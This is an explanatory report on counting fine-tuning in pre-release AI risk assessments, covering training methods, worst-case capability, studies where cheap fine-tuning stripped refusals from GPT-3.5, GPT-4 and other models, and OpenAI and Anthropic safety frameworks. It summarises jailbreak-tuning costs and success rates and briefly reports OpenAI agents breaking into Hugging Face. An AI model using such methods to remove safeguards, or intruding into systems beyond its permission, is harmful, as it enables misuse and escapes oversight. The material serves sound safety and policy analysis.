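# Counting fine-tuning in a model's risk assessment before release

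## What a released model is and what fine-tuning can make of it

Before a company releases a new AI model, it usually tests how much the model could help someone do serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The company compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which its own framework or the law requires stronger safeguards. The test describes the model as released, but customers and attackers can train many models further, and a short course of extra training can change what a model will do and sometimes what it can do. The developer therefore has to decide whether it is assessing the model it ships or the models that other people can make from it.

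A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it continues any text it receives. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a corpus of trillions of words and word fragments. Models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. A shorter phase of post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. The developer may also add filters that block dangerous questions or answers, and have staff watch for abuse. Users encounter the model's released behaviour, which is what it does as shipped, with its refusals and safeguards in place.

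Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data or tasks, at a small fraction of the original training cost. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on fine-tuning, limits the term to methods that update the model's parameters. This excludes prompting, which can improve a model's answers but leaves its parameters unchanged.

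### Two ways to train a finished model

In supervised fine-tuning, the simpler method, the customer writes a file of prompts, each with the response the model should give, and training adjusts the weights until similar responses become likely. According to OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, ten examples are the minimum, and improvements appear with 50 to 100. Training may take several minutes or some hours.

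A customer who can recognise a good answer but cannot write one can use reinforcement learning (RL) instead of example answers. The customer supplies questions and a grader, a program that scores answers. The model produces several answers to each question, the grader scores them, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so. The process then repeats. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide says that a model with a 0% success rate at a task cannot improve at it this way, which matters for risk. If every answer scores zero, the scores give no basis for making one answer more likely than another. A determined trainer can get round this, for instance by using a grader that gives partial credit, or by first training the model on example answers to get it to its first success.

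Whoever fine-tunes a model also chooses how many weights to change. Full fine-tuning updates all of them, and the largest models now have more than a trillion. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes it as wasteful to use a terabit of weights to store what a model learns from a gigabit or a megabit of data. The usual way to train fewer weights is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For each large table of weights, LoRA adds two narrow tables whose product has the same shape as the original, and the model uses the sum of the original and that product. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 holds 16 million numbers, while two add-on tables of 4,000 by 16 and 16 by 4,000 hold 128,000 in total, or 0.8% as many.

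Microsoft uses LoRA in its own hosted service, according to its *Fine-tuning* guide. Thinking Machines' *LoRA primer* reports that for RL, even very small add-ons perform as well as full fine-tuning. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared the weight tables after each kind of training and found very different structure, so equal scores on the practised task may not mean equal behaviour elsewhere. LoRA matters to a risk assessment mainly because it lowers the price of fine-tuning. Many people who could never afford to update a trillion weights can afford to train an add-on, and they can pass it to others as a separate file.

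### Removing refusals and adding skill

A model can score low on a dangerous task because it refuses or because it lacks the skill, and each problem takes a different kind of training to fix. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which reports OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, distinguishes the two kinds. Anti-refusal training removes refusals without teaching new skills. Capability training raises a model's skill in a particular field, for example by having it practise on hundreds of hacking puzzles. Malicious fine-tuning is fine-tuning of either kind that aims to make the model more useful for harm.

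Either change can happen without anyone intending harm. Wallace and colleagues point out that a model can gain a dangerous skill as a by-product of training for ordinary science or security work, and Li and colleagues found in experiments that fine-tuning on entirely benign examples can weaken a model's safety training.

Before scoring a model on a task, evaluators try to get its best performance, which is called capability elicitation. They write better prompts, supply tools and allow several attempts. They may also test a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing. Anti-refusal training produces this kind of model, so its score already includes what an attacker gains by removing refusals, but not what the attacker gains by then teaching the model virology. Removing refusals adds nothing if the released model never refused, as Wallace and colleagues found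 on their hacking tests.

Removing a model's refusals clearly exposes skills it already had, but RL researchers disagree about whether capability training adds skills or only brings out more of what was already there. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines terms for this dispute. A model's capability boundary is the set of problems it can solve at least once in unlimited attempts. Training achieves capability expansion if the trained model can solve at least one problem outside the original model's boundary. It achieves an efficiency improvement on a problem if both models can solve it and the trained model is more likely to succeed on a single try.

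Taken literally, this boundary is too generous. A language model gives almost any text a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce nearly anything, including the answer. In practice, researchers limit the number of attempts to k and report pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts.

Results conflict on whether RL lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an RL run on the open model Qwen3-14B that raised single-try success by 2.1 percentage points but lowered success within 64 tries from 66.7% to 63.3%. This suggests that RL made the model more reliable but enabled it to solve essentially no new problems. The drop is small, though, and would amount to one problem on a test of thirty. *KARL* (2026), a paper on agents that search for information, suggests that RL can extend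 what a model solves. After three rounds of RL, the trained model did better in two attempts than the original, GLM 4.5 Air, did in sixteen, though the original might have caught up with more attempts.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) lists published work on both sides and favours the view that training creates new skills. It argues that by practising small steps, a model can learn to chain them into solutions it did not produce before. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) describes a range rather than two alternatives. At one end, training makes the model more consistent in giving answers it already tends to give. Further along, training makes rare answers more common, then finds new ones through search or interaction. At the far end, the model needs information or tools that reward alone cannot provide.

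A risk assessment can leave much of this unsettled. If one model designs a working attack once in 64 tries and another does so every second try, they have the same boundary, but only the second is useful to an attacker who cannot tell the good attempt from the 63 bad ones. Reliability matters wherever failure has serious consequences or success is hard to check, so it makes sense to count both a wider boundary and greater reliability as products of capability training.

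### Who controls the training

In hosted fine-tuning, a customer orders the training through the provider's service, and the weights stay on the provider's or its cloud partner's machines. At OpenAI, the customer uploads a data file and gets back a model ID, which it uses to send requests to the new model. The provider can screen the data, close an account or end the service, and OpenAI is ending its service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining active customers cannot create new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already tuned keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

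An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. When GPT-4o turned out to be excessively flattering after an update in April 2025, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same for the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month, because it cannot reach the downloaded copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes release as a one-way step, since a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them afterwards.

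Someone who steals a model's weights can do roughly what someone who downloads openly released weights can do. He can run any training he can pay for, without being screened and without an account that the developer could close. The developer did not choose to release the weights and may not know that they were stolen. The main difference from an open release is that fewer people may get the weights, since a thief may keep them to himself.

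When a model's weights are open or stolen, the obstacle left inside the model is its tamper resistance, meaning how much further training it withstands before a safeguard fails or a removed capability returns. Tamper resistance can make an attack harder but cannot rule one out. Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards.

### The question in symbols

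Call the model M, and let C(M) be its score on some dangerous task as released. Let B be the attacker budget: the money, compute, data, skill and time that an assessment assumes the person modifying the model has. It is easiest to think of B as a sum of dollars. Then C*(M, B) is the highest score over all modifications of M that cost no more than B:

C*(M, B) = the maximum of C(M′) over every model M′ that someone can make from M for B or less.

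The M′ that reaches this maximum is the worst-case variant. A conventional assessment compares C(M) with the capability threshold, whereas the proposed assessment compares C*(M, B) with it. Wallace and colleagues explain why in criticizing earlier open-weight releases, whose developers estimated harm by how often the model refused unsafe prompts. They argue that such tests study only the released version, which a determined attacker will modify.

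An attacker can leave the model unchanged, so C*(M, B) is never lower than C(M), and a bigger budget can never reduce it. But an attacker whose budget is large enough to train an equally strong model from scratch doesn't need M, so C* no longer measures anything about the release under review. An assessor therefore has to decide how large a budget to assume before C* is meaningful.

Nobody can measure C* exactly. Evaluators try some recipes and report the best score they reach, but somebody else may have a better recipe. Under the definition used here, a simulated attack can therefore only give a lower bound on C*, although Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering gives tighter upper bounds on what attackers could extract. A helpful-only score is also a lower bound, and usually a looser one.

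An attacker's costs depend on who controls the training. On a hosted service the attacker must also pay to get past the screening and to replace banned accounts, so a thousand dollars buys less than it would with the weights on his own machine. Tse and colleagues base a rule on this difference. They would judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor can extract from it through fine-tuning (C*), and a proprietary model by the system as the provider runs it (C). Hosted fine-tuning doesn't fit this rule well, because customers can retrain the model even though it is closed. Elsewhere in the document, Tse and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning services can override the guardrails of hosted models.

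An invented example shows how the two rules can give different results. The threshold is 60 and the budget is $1,000. Model A scores 40 as released and can reach at most 70 with $1,000 of tuning. Model B (unrelated to the budget B) scores 45 as released and can reach at most 48 with the same budget.

| Invented model | Score as released, C(M) | Best score for $1,000, C*(M, $1,000) | Conventional rule | Proposed rule |
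|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 70 | below threshold | above threshold |
| Model B | 45 | 48 | below threshold | below threshold |

Both models pass on their released scores, and model B looks more dangerous than model A. After fine-tuning, model A scores 10 points above the limit and model B scores 12 points below it. A company that wanted to release only the safer model would choose A based on the released scores but B based on the tuned scores.

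Both rules leave out what attackers can already get elsewhere. If anyone can download a model that scores 75 on the same task, a tuned model A adds little. The risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools is called marginal risk, and an assessor can work it out from either score.

Whether a helpful-only test would have caught model A depends on where its 30 extra points come from. If the model could already explain most of the material but refused to, the helpful-only version might score 65, and the evaluators would see the problem before release. If it never refused and the $1,000 paid for practice, the helpful-only score would stay at 40 and model A would pass.

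## OpenAI's fine-tuning service and the loss of refusals

An attacker who wants a more dangerous model can start by removing its refusals, and researchers using OpenAI's fine-tuning service found that this costs little. They ran their experiments from 2023 to 2025 on models that OpenAI is now retiring, so the exact figures are out of date, but they remain the best-known measurements of how customers' fine-tuning affects a commercial model's safety training.

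### What OpenAI opened to customers

OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper and weaker model than GPT-4, on August 22, 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI now lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for specific tasks* (2023). OpenAI advertised the service as a way to make the model always answer in German, format its output reliably or match a company's tone of voice. Training cost $0.008 per thousand tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads), so three passes over a file of 100,000 tokens cost $2.40. OpenAI said it would screen customers' data to "preserve the default model's safety features".

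OpenAI was slower to offer fine-tuning for its stronger models. At its developer conference in November 2023, it announced an experimental programme for fine-tuning GPT-4 (DesignRush, 2023). On August 20, 2024, it opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o to all paying developers. In 2025 it added reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini for verified organisations. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates* describes this as the first time customers could tune one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

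### Ten examples for less than 20 cents

By October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues had tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo still refused harmful requests after this kind of training (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*). They collected 330 such requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies forbid. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share that got a 5.

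Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo for five passes over ten harmful examples raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. Using more examples made little difference, with rates of 87.0% for 50 examples and 91.8% for 100. Meta's small open-weight model Llama-2-7b-Chat was slightly more resistant. Its rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with 50.

At OpenAI's rates, 20 cents pays for training on 25,000 tokens. With five passes over the data, that allows at most 5,000 tokens of distinct text, or roughly 4,000 words. This is far too little to teach a model eleven kinds of misconduct, so the tuned model must have drawn almost entirely on material it had already learned and previously refused to provide. Qi and colleagues interpret their result similarly, suggesting that safety training of this period made relatively surface-level changes to a model.

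### Losing refusals by accident

The same team also fine-tuned both models on harmless data. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct is a similar collection for models that handle images. A single pass through the data weakened safety in every case they tried. The starting rates in the table differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which affects how readily the model refuses.

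| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

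Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the loss of refusals. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses some of what it learned earlier as it learns something new. The other is that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, so a model trained only to comply gets worse at refusing. They didn't determine which explanation is right from their experiments.

The loss of refusals also varied by type of request. With all the harmless datasets, both models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other kinds. A customer who spot-checks a tuned model with a few requests of the kinds it still tends to refuse could easily conclude that nothing has changed.

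Mixing examples of proper refusals into the Alpaca data helped somewhat. Adding 500 examples reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning from 31.8% to 19.7%, but with 1,000 examples it was 22.1%. Both rates were still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model into a chatbot for high-school students. The company means no harm, and screening for malicious data is little help when the data isn't malicious. But the chatbot may refuse harmful requests much less often than the model whose safety results the company read before buying.

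### GPT-4, and then everyone else

Fine-tuning also removed most of GPT-4's refusals in a test, although GPT-4 was a stronger model with more safety work behind it. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) report the test in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, which came from a red-teaming project (an authorised attack to find weaknesses) with OpenAI. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train refusals.) They tuned GPT-4 on 340 examples, then gave both versions 59 requests that broke OpenAI's terms of service. The original complied with 6.8% of them and the tuned version with 94.9%, which works out at 4 and 56 requests.

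The original model's four lapses were mild, such as giving tax advice and writing an article promoting gambling, but the tuned model went much further. The researchers also wrote 16 more difficult requests. The tuned model answered ten outright and the other six after further prompting, while the original kept refusing those six.

Zhan and colleagues put the total cost below $245. About $180 went to preparing the examples. The remaining $63.18 was their guess at the price of tuning GPT-4, for which OpenAI had not yet published a rate. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning* later listed $90 per million tokens, and at that rate the same tuning would cost about $24.

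An attacker who removed most of GPT-4's refusals through fine-tuning kept most of its general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, the tuned model scored 81.3%, compared with 82.0% for the original and 69.0% for untuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. On three other tests, it scored two or three points below the original.

OpenAI added mitigations after Zhan and colleagues disclosed their results. When they ran the attack again, they found it harder but still possible.

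Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, showed that the problem extended beyond OpenAI and the models of 2023. The team, mostly from the research institute FAR.AI, attacked five OpenAI models up to GPT-4.1, three of Google's Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, though it ran only partial tests on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A tuning job on these closed models cost $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours.

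They graded the results with StrongREJECT, a set of 60 forbidden requests. Its grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Their most effective tuning method reached 0.8 or more. Without tuning, several strong jailbreak prompts (wordings designed to trick a model into complying) scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. Getting a version of GPT-4.1 that no longer refused took ten minutes of an engineer's time and less than an hour in total.

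Here too, the models mostly kept their general ability. Three of the four OpenAI models tested on MMLU scored about as well as before tuning, while GPT-4.1 mini scored worse after every kind of tuning. In several cases the newer models looked easier to attack than the older ones, so waiting for the next generation was not a solution.

### Does a tunable model come with an "evil twin"?

Murphy and colleagues conclude that, until someone invents tamper-resistant safeguards, companies and policymakers should treat releasing any tunable model as also releasing its "evil twin", a model just as capable as the original and usable for any malicious purpose within its capabilities.

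The condition about tamper resistance still seems to have applied in 2026. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences against malicious fine-tuning weaken as training continues. It assumes an attacker who has the weights and controls every aspect of the training, including its length. It also notes that some defences were designed for fine-tuning services, where the provider can also control the later training. A provider can therefore use protections that are unavailable to a developer who has published the weights.

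Judging by the general test scores, the twin is about as capable as the original if the attacker only removes refusals. It is more capable if the attacker then buys capability training. In the notation introduced earlier, the twin will normally score at least C(M) on a dangerous task, and it can't score more than C*(M, B) for any budget B that covers the tuning.

The phrase "any malicious purpose" is too broad. Even after an attacker successfully fine-tunes a model on OpenAI's service, the model stays on OpenAI's machines, and the attacker has to send it every request through an OpenAI account. OpenAI can run a separate classifier over the requests and answers, watch for suspicious use, and close the account. Fine-tuning doesn't remove these safeguards because they aren't part of the model's weights.

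Providers did claim to have safeguards of this sort. In *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI promised continuous automated safety tests on tuned models and monitoring of how customers used them, and Microsoft Azure advertised built-in guardrails for tuned models. Murphy and colleagues set out to study a threat involving screening and size limits on the training data. They did not set out to test what a provider could do after tuning, so their statement that "all safeguards can be destroyed" goes beyond their experiments.

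Murphy and colleagues got their answers from commercial services, so whatever outside safeguards those services used to check answers at the time failed to block them. Li and colleagues also describe an experiment on GPT-4 in which an attack beat four layers of defence, including a set of classifiers on the model's output.

Still, collecting answers to 60 test questions is a much smaller job than getting months of help with a weapon from a monitored account. The longer project gives the provider many more chances to notice the misuse. None of these studies measured how many attackers a provider would catch.

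The evil-twin claim is almost literally true of an open-weight model, which has no safeguards outside the weights unless the person running it adds some. A hosted model also has an evil twin, but the provider controls access to it, so the danger depends on how good the provider's checks are. Li and colleagues' more cautious version of the claim, that releasing tunable models may substantially weaken guardrails in practice, fits the evidence better.

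Because OpenAI hosts the fine-tuned models, it can also eventually shut them down. It set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for every fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, regardless of what customers had trained them to do. A later OpenAI timetable lists January 14, 2027 for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

### What the studies did not measure

The three studies measured whether models would answer and, to some extent, whether the answers looked good. None of them shows that tuning made a model better at anything dangerous. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that StrongREJECT measures whether an answer is direct and lucid, but not whether it is correct or complete. A detailed recipe for a poison that would never work could score as well as a recipe for one that would. Qi and colleagues call their own measure somewhat conceptual, since it ignores how realistic or how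 large each harm would be.

The steady MMLU scores make it unlikely that tuning badly damaged the models, but answers to exam questions are weak evidence of whether a model can plan a cyberattack. Murphy and colleagues also tested the models only on answering questions, not as agents that use tools to carry out tasks.

The service could do more than remove refusals. OpenAI's customers were paying for better performance, and some reported getting it. The company Cosine built Genie, a software-engineering assistant, on a tuned GPT-4o. Genie scored 30.08% on the full version of SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, where the previous best was 19.27%. Accordance reported a 40% improvement after using reinforcement learning to tune a model for tax and accounting work.

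These success stories come from OpenAI's own announcements and should be read with that in mind. The software around the model presumably contributed to Genie's score, along with the tuning. But if customers could make a model noticeably better at programming or tax, a similar effort in a dangerous field would probably have some effect too. None of the three teams tried this, but OpenAI later did in its worst-case test of gpt-oss.

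### What an assessor can still count

Once a company lets customers fine-tune a model, its assessor can no longer treat the released model's refusal rate or its resistance to jailbreak prompts as evidence that the model is safe from misuse, because an attacker with $50 can fine-tune the model instead. A low score on a dangerous task isn't evidence of safety either if the model got it by refusing to try.

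Refusal rates are still useful for describing the model that ordinary users get. Fine-tuning makes them out of date, even when the customer means no harm, so they have to be measured again on the tuned model.

The assessment can still count safeguards outside the model's weights if someone has tested them on fine-tuned models. A classifier tested only on a cautious model's answers may have had very few harmful answers to catch.

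Once fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, the most important evidence left is what the model fails to do when it doesn't refuse. Murphy and colleagues ask companies to test any tunable model's capabilities thoroughly before release and to argue that it could not cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed. This standard is strict for a hosted service because it gives the provider no credit for monitoring. But a company that tests just a helpful-only model will still miss any abilities an attacker could add through capability training.

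## What company safety frameworks say about fine-tuning

AI companies write their own rules for testing models before release and publish them in safety frameworks. These frameworks list the dangerous capabilities a developer looks for, the thresholds that call for stronger safeguards, and how it will test its models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their frameworks since 2023 and now promise less testing of fine-tuned models than they once did.

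How close an assessor gets to C*(M, B) under a framework depends on whether evaluators test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, whether they train it for the dangerous task, and whose resources they try to match. For a company that sells customization, it also matters whether the framework requires it to test the model again if it offers fine-tuning. The exact wording matters because a company can commit to a test, say it usually aims to run it, or leave it out.

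### OpenAI's promise of 2023

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, marked as a beta, on December 18, 2023. OpenAI (2023) reasoned that fine-tuning and other tailoring, such as specially written prompts, may bring out more of a model's capability in a particular field, so it promised to test the "worst known case" in each field. Evaluators would test base models with good prompts, and also "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector without any mitigations in place". For hacking, that means a model that is trained to hack and doesn't refuse, so the promise covered both anti-refusal training and capability training.

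OpenAI planned to run the same tests on two versions of each model, one without mitigations, which was this worst case, and one with them. It would use the score without mitigations to guide its security and to judge how much work the mitigations needed. It would release a model only if the version with mitigations scored "medium" or lower on a scale from low to critical. A model could therefore score "high" after training for hacking and still be released if the version with mitigations scored "medium".

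This approach works if nobody outside the company can fine-tune the model, but OpenAI was already selling fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Qi and colleagues had shown that it could cheaply remove the model's refusals. OpenAI wrote that it would also look for the worst known case among safeguarded models, but it did not mention that a customer might remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

### What version 2 put in its place

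In the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025), OpenAI dropped the score for the safeguarded model. In the change log, it called re-running capability tests on such a model a "flawed approach". OpenAI now assesses capabilities and safeguards in separate reports, which go to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The thresholds are High, for a model that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for one that opens new routes. For example, a model that can automate whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets is High.

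OpenAI's evaluators try to approximate everything that the attacker in its threat model could get out of the model. They use the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps) and a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons. They no longer train every model for the dangerous task. Instead, OpenAI adjusts the effort to the access it expects attackers to have, and its one example is fine-tuning the model if it will release the weights. OpenAI did this in its worst-case test of gpt-oss.

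There is a reasonable argument for the change. If nobody outside the company can train a model, testing a version trained for hacking measures a danger that exists only in the company's own laboratory. Making such a version for every field also takes time, and OpenAI wrote in the same document that it needed tests that could keep up with its more frequent releases.

The argument is weaker if someone steals the weights. OpenAI requires its High security standard only for models that reach High capability. The framework's security requirements are therefore weakest for models that fell short of High, and evaluators may never have trained those models for the dangerous task.

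It is less clear how OpenAI's framework applies to hosted fine-tuning. OpenAI gives the release of weights only as an example, so an evaluator who applies the principle would also fine-tune a closed model if customers can fine-tune it, while one who follows only the example would not.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework does, however, list "enabling finetuning", along with releasing weights, as a significant change that can lead to a new assessment of an existing model. This applies only if the change makes the earlier capabilities or safeguards report "no longer reasonably applicable" and there is a plausible chance that the model reaches a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

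Suppose a model scores a little below High for cyberattacks, and OpenAI wants to let customers train it by reinforcement learning. The group could decide that the old capabilities report still applies, because the evaluators already tested a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Or it could order new tests, but these would add little unless the evaluators trained the model on hacking tasks, as a customer could. Version 2 allows evaluators to do this training but doesn't require it.

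A footnote covers models that OpenAI fine-tunes itself. If the original model was below High, the fine-tuned one will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. This is sensible when the company knows what it trained the model to do. OpenAI does not extend the rule to models fine-tuned by customers, for which it would be a poor rule because the provider knows much less about what a customer is trying to achieve.

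Once a model has reached High, OpenAI could restrict access to fine-tuning as a safeguard, allowing it for some users and denying it to others, as it could with higher usage limits. A vetted laboratory might be able to tune a model that the public can only use as it is. Below High, the framework doesn't require safeguards of this standard, and the company relies on the capability score to decide that the model doesn't need them. An error in that score matters most for a model just below High, since a customer's training could push it over the threshold while the lighter safeguards stay in place.

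### Whether version 2 is still current

OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026. OpenAI (2026) presented it as an account of how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and added that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't mention customers' fine-tuning or testing a version of a model that never refuses.

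It does repeat version 2's caution that one round of capability elicitation gives a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. OpenAI also promises there to update its report on a model covered by the EU AI Act if its grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold, for example because "further post-training" has materially changed the model's capabilities. Fine-tuning by a customer is further post-training in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI probably meant its own updates, and it doesn't say whether a customer's would count.

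In August 2026 OpenAI announced it would change the Preparedness Framework. By then its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its unreleased model Astra looked as if it might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite in progress. The changes OpenAI set out were about monitoring and isolating its own training runs and aligning its models better.

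Version 2 still seems to contain OpenAI's current rules on fine-tuning, as no newer version appears to have followed so far. *Path to Astra*, in which OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on September 1, links to the company's 2025 announcement of version 2. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated November 18, describes new safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a review before each stage of development.

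Astra also gives some idea of how firmly a framework binds the company that wrote it. OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it then seems to have rated a model Critical without doing so. This broke no promise, because OpenAI had only stated an expectation. Much of version 2 has similar wording, including the passage on fine-tuning, where OpenAI's tests "are intended to" approximate an attacker and "should be" adjusted to the attacker's access. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of version 2, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI never states how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

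### Anthropic's realistic attacker

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on May 14, 2025. For a model that needed full testing, it required Anthropic to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold unless widely accessible ways of improving finished models advanced surprisingly fast. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it would act as though the model had passed the threshold and apply its stricter safeguards, called ASL-3.

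As part of the proof, Anthropic had to show that researchers had tried and failed to elicit dangerous help from the model, with enough resources to let them extrapolate to realistic attackers. It told the researchers to assume that someone might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, and therefore to test versions without the safety training. Anthropic said it would "at minimum" fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less.

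Anthropic was less definite about training a model for the dangerous task than about training it not to refuse. It promised to "consider" how much a model might gain from the resources of a realistic attacker, including fine-tuning. Evaluators had to do the anti-refusal training, but they could satisfy this rule by estimating the gain, so a written argument might be enough for capability training in virology, for example.

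Of these documents, Version 2.2 comes closest to describing the attacker's fine-tuning budget B. Anthropic defined "widely accessible" techniques as those available to a moderately resourced group, and excluded any that needed large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. It gave no figure in dollars or computing power, so two evaluators could apply the rule honestly and still assume budgets that differed by a factor of a hundred.

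In a footnote to the same passage, Anthropic considered its own customers. It wrote that it left headroom in case someone modified the model through one of Anthropic's fine-tuning products, or stole it, in the months after testing, and made it into a model that had reached a threshold. If S is the score in the test, T the threshold and h the headroom, the rule is roughly that the model passes if

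S + h < T.

Anthropic gave no value for h and admitted that estimating these later effects was very difficult. The invented models from the start show part of the difficulty. With the threshold at 60, tuning can raise model A's score from 40 to 70 but model B's only from 45 to 48. If neither model ever refused, both would keep their released scores of 40 and 45 in Anthropic's test.

With a headroom of 10, both models pass, although a customer could take A well past the threshold. With a headroom of 20, both fail, although B is safe. With a headroom of 17, A passes at 57 and B fails at 62, the reverse of the correct result. No single value of h can fail A and pass B, because A starts with the lower score. The headroom has to differ between models, and the obvious way to find out how much a model needs is to fine-tune it and measure the result.

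Version 2.2 did not require a new assessment just because Anthropic offered fine-tuning. It did require a full assessment once six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated, even if the model hadn't changed. This rule accounted for later progress that a single test before release misses. As people find better training recipes, C*(M, B) rises for the same model and budget.

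For models above the threshold, Anthropic had to show that attackers with realistic access were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. It noted that this might be difficult or impossible to show if it released the weights or gave untrusted users "unmoderated" fine-tuning. Anthropic didn't forbid fine-tuning these models, and its wording suggests that a company could still offer it by vetting customers and checking what they train.

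### What Anthropic took out in 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced these rules with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it calls a comprehensive rewrite (Anthropic, 2026). The main text of version 3.4, in effect from July 8, no longer contains the rule on elicitation, the realistic attacker or the headroom for fine-tuning products (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each model covered, the report must describe the tests and their results, the safeguards, and Anthropic's reasons for accepting the remaining risk. Anthropic says AI is developing too fast for it to specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic's policy no longer requires its evaluators to fine-tune the models they test. They may well still do so, but a customer who wants to know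 has to check each report.

Version 3.4 still mentions modified models, but in a different role. They appear in Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which are separate from what it will do itself. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that its developer argue convincingly that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by accessing or changing the model without authorization, "including via stolen or modified model weights". Anthropic recommends the same for models that could automate the work of large research teams.

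In its industry recommendations, Anthropic treats modification as something for security staff to prevent. It suggests protection roughly at SL4, a high level on a scale devised by the research institute RAND, and doesn't ask evaluators to modify a model to measure it. The phrase about unauthorized changes doesn't cover customers who pay for fine-tuning, because they have permission. The same recommendation does include harm through a company's products, and a fine-tuning service is presumably one of those, although Anthropic doesn't name it. Anthropic also states that it cannot unconditionally commit to the industry recommendations on its own.

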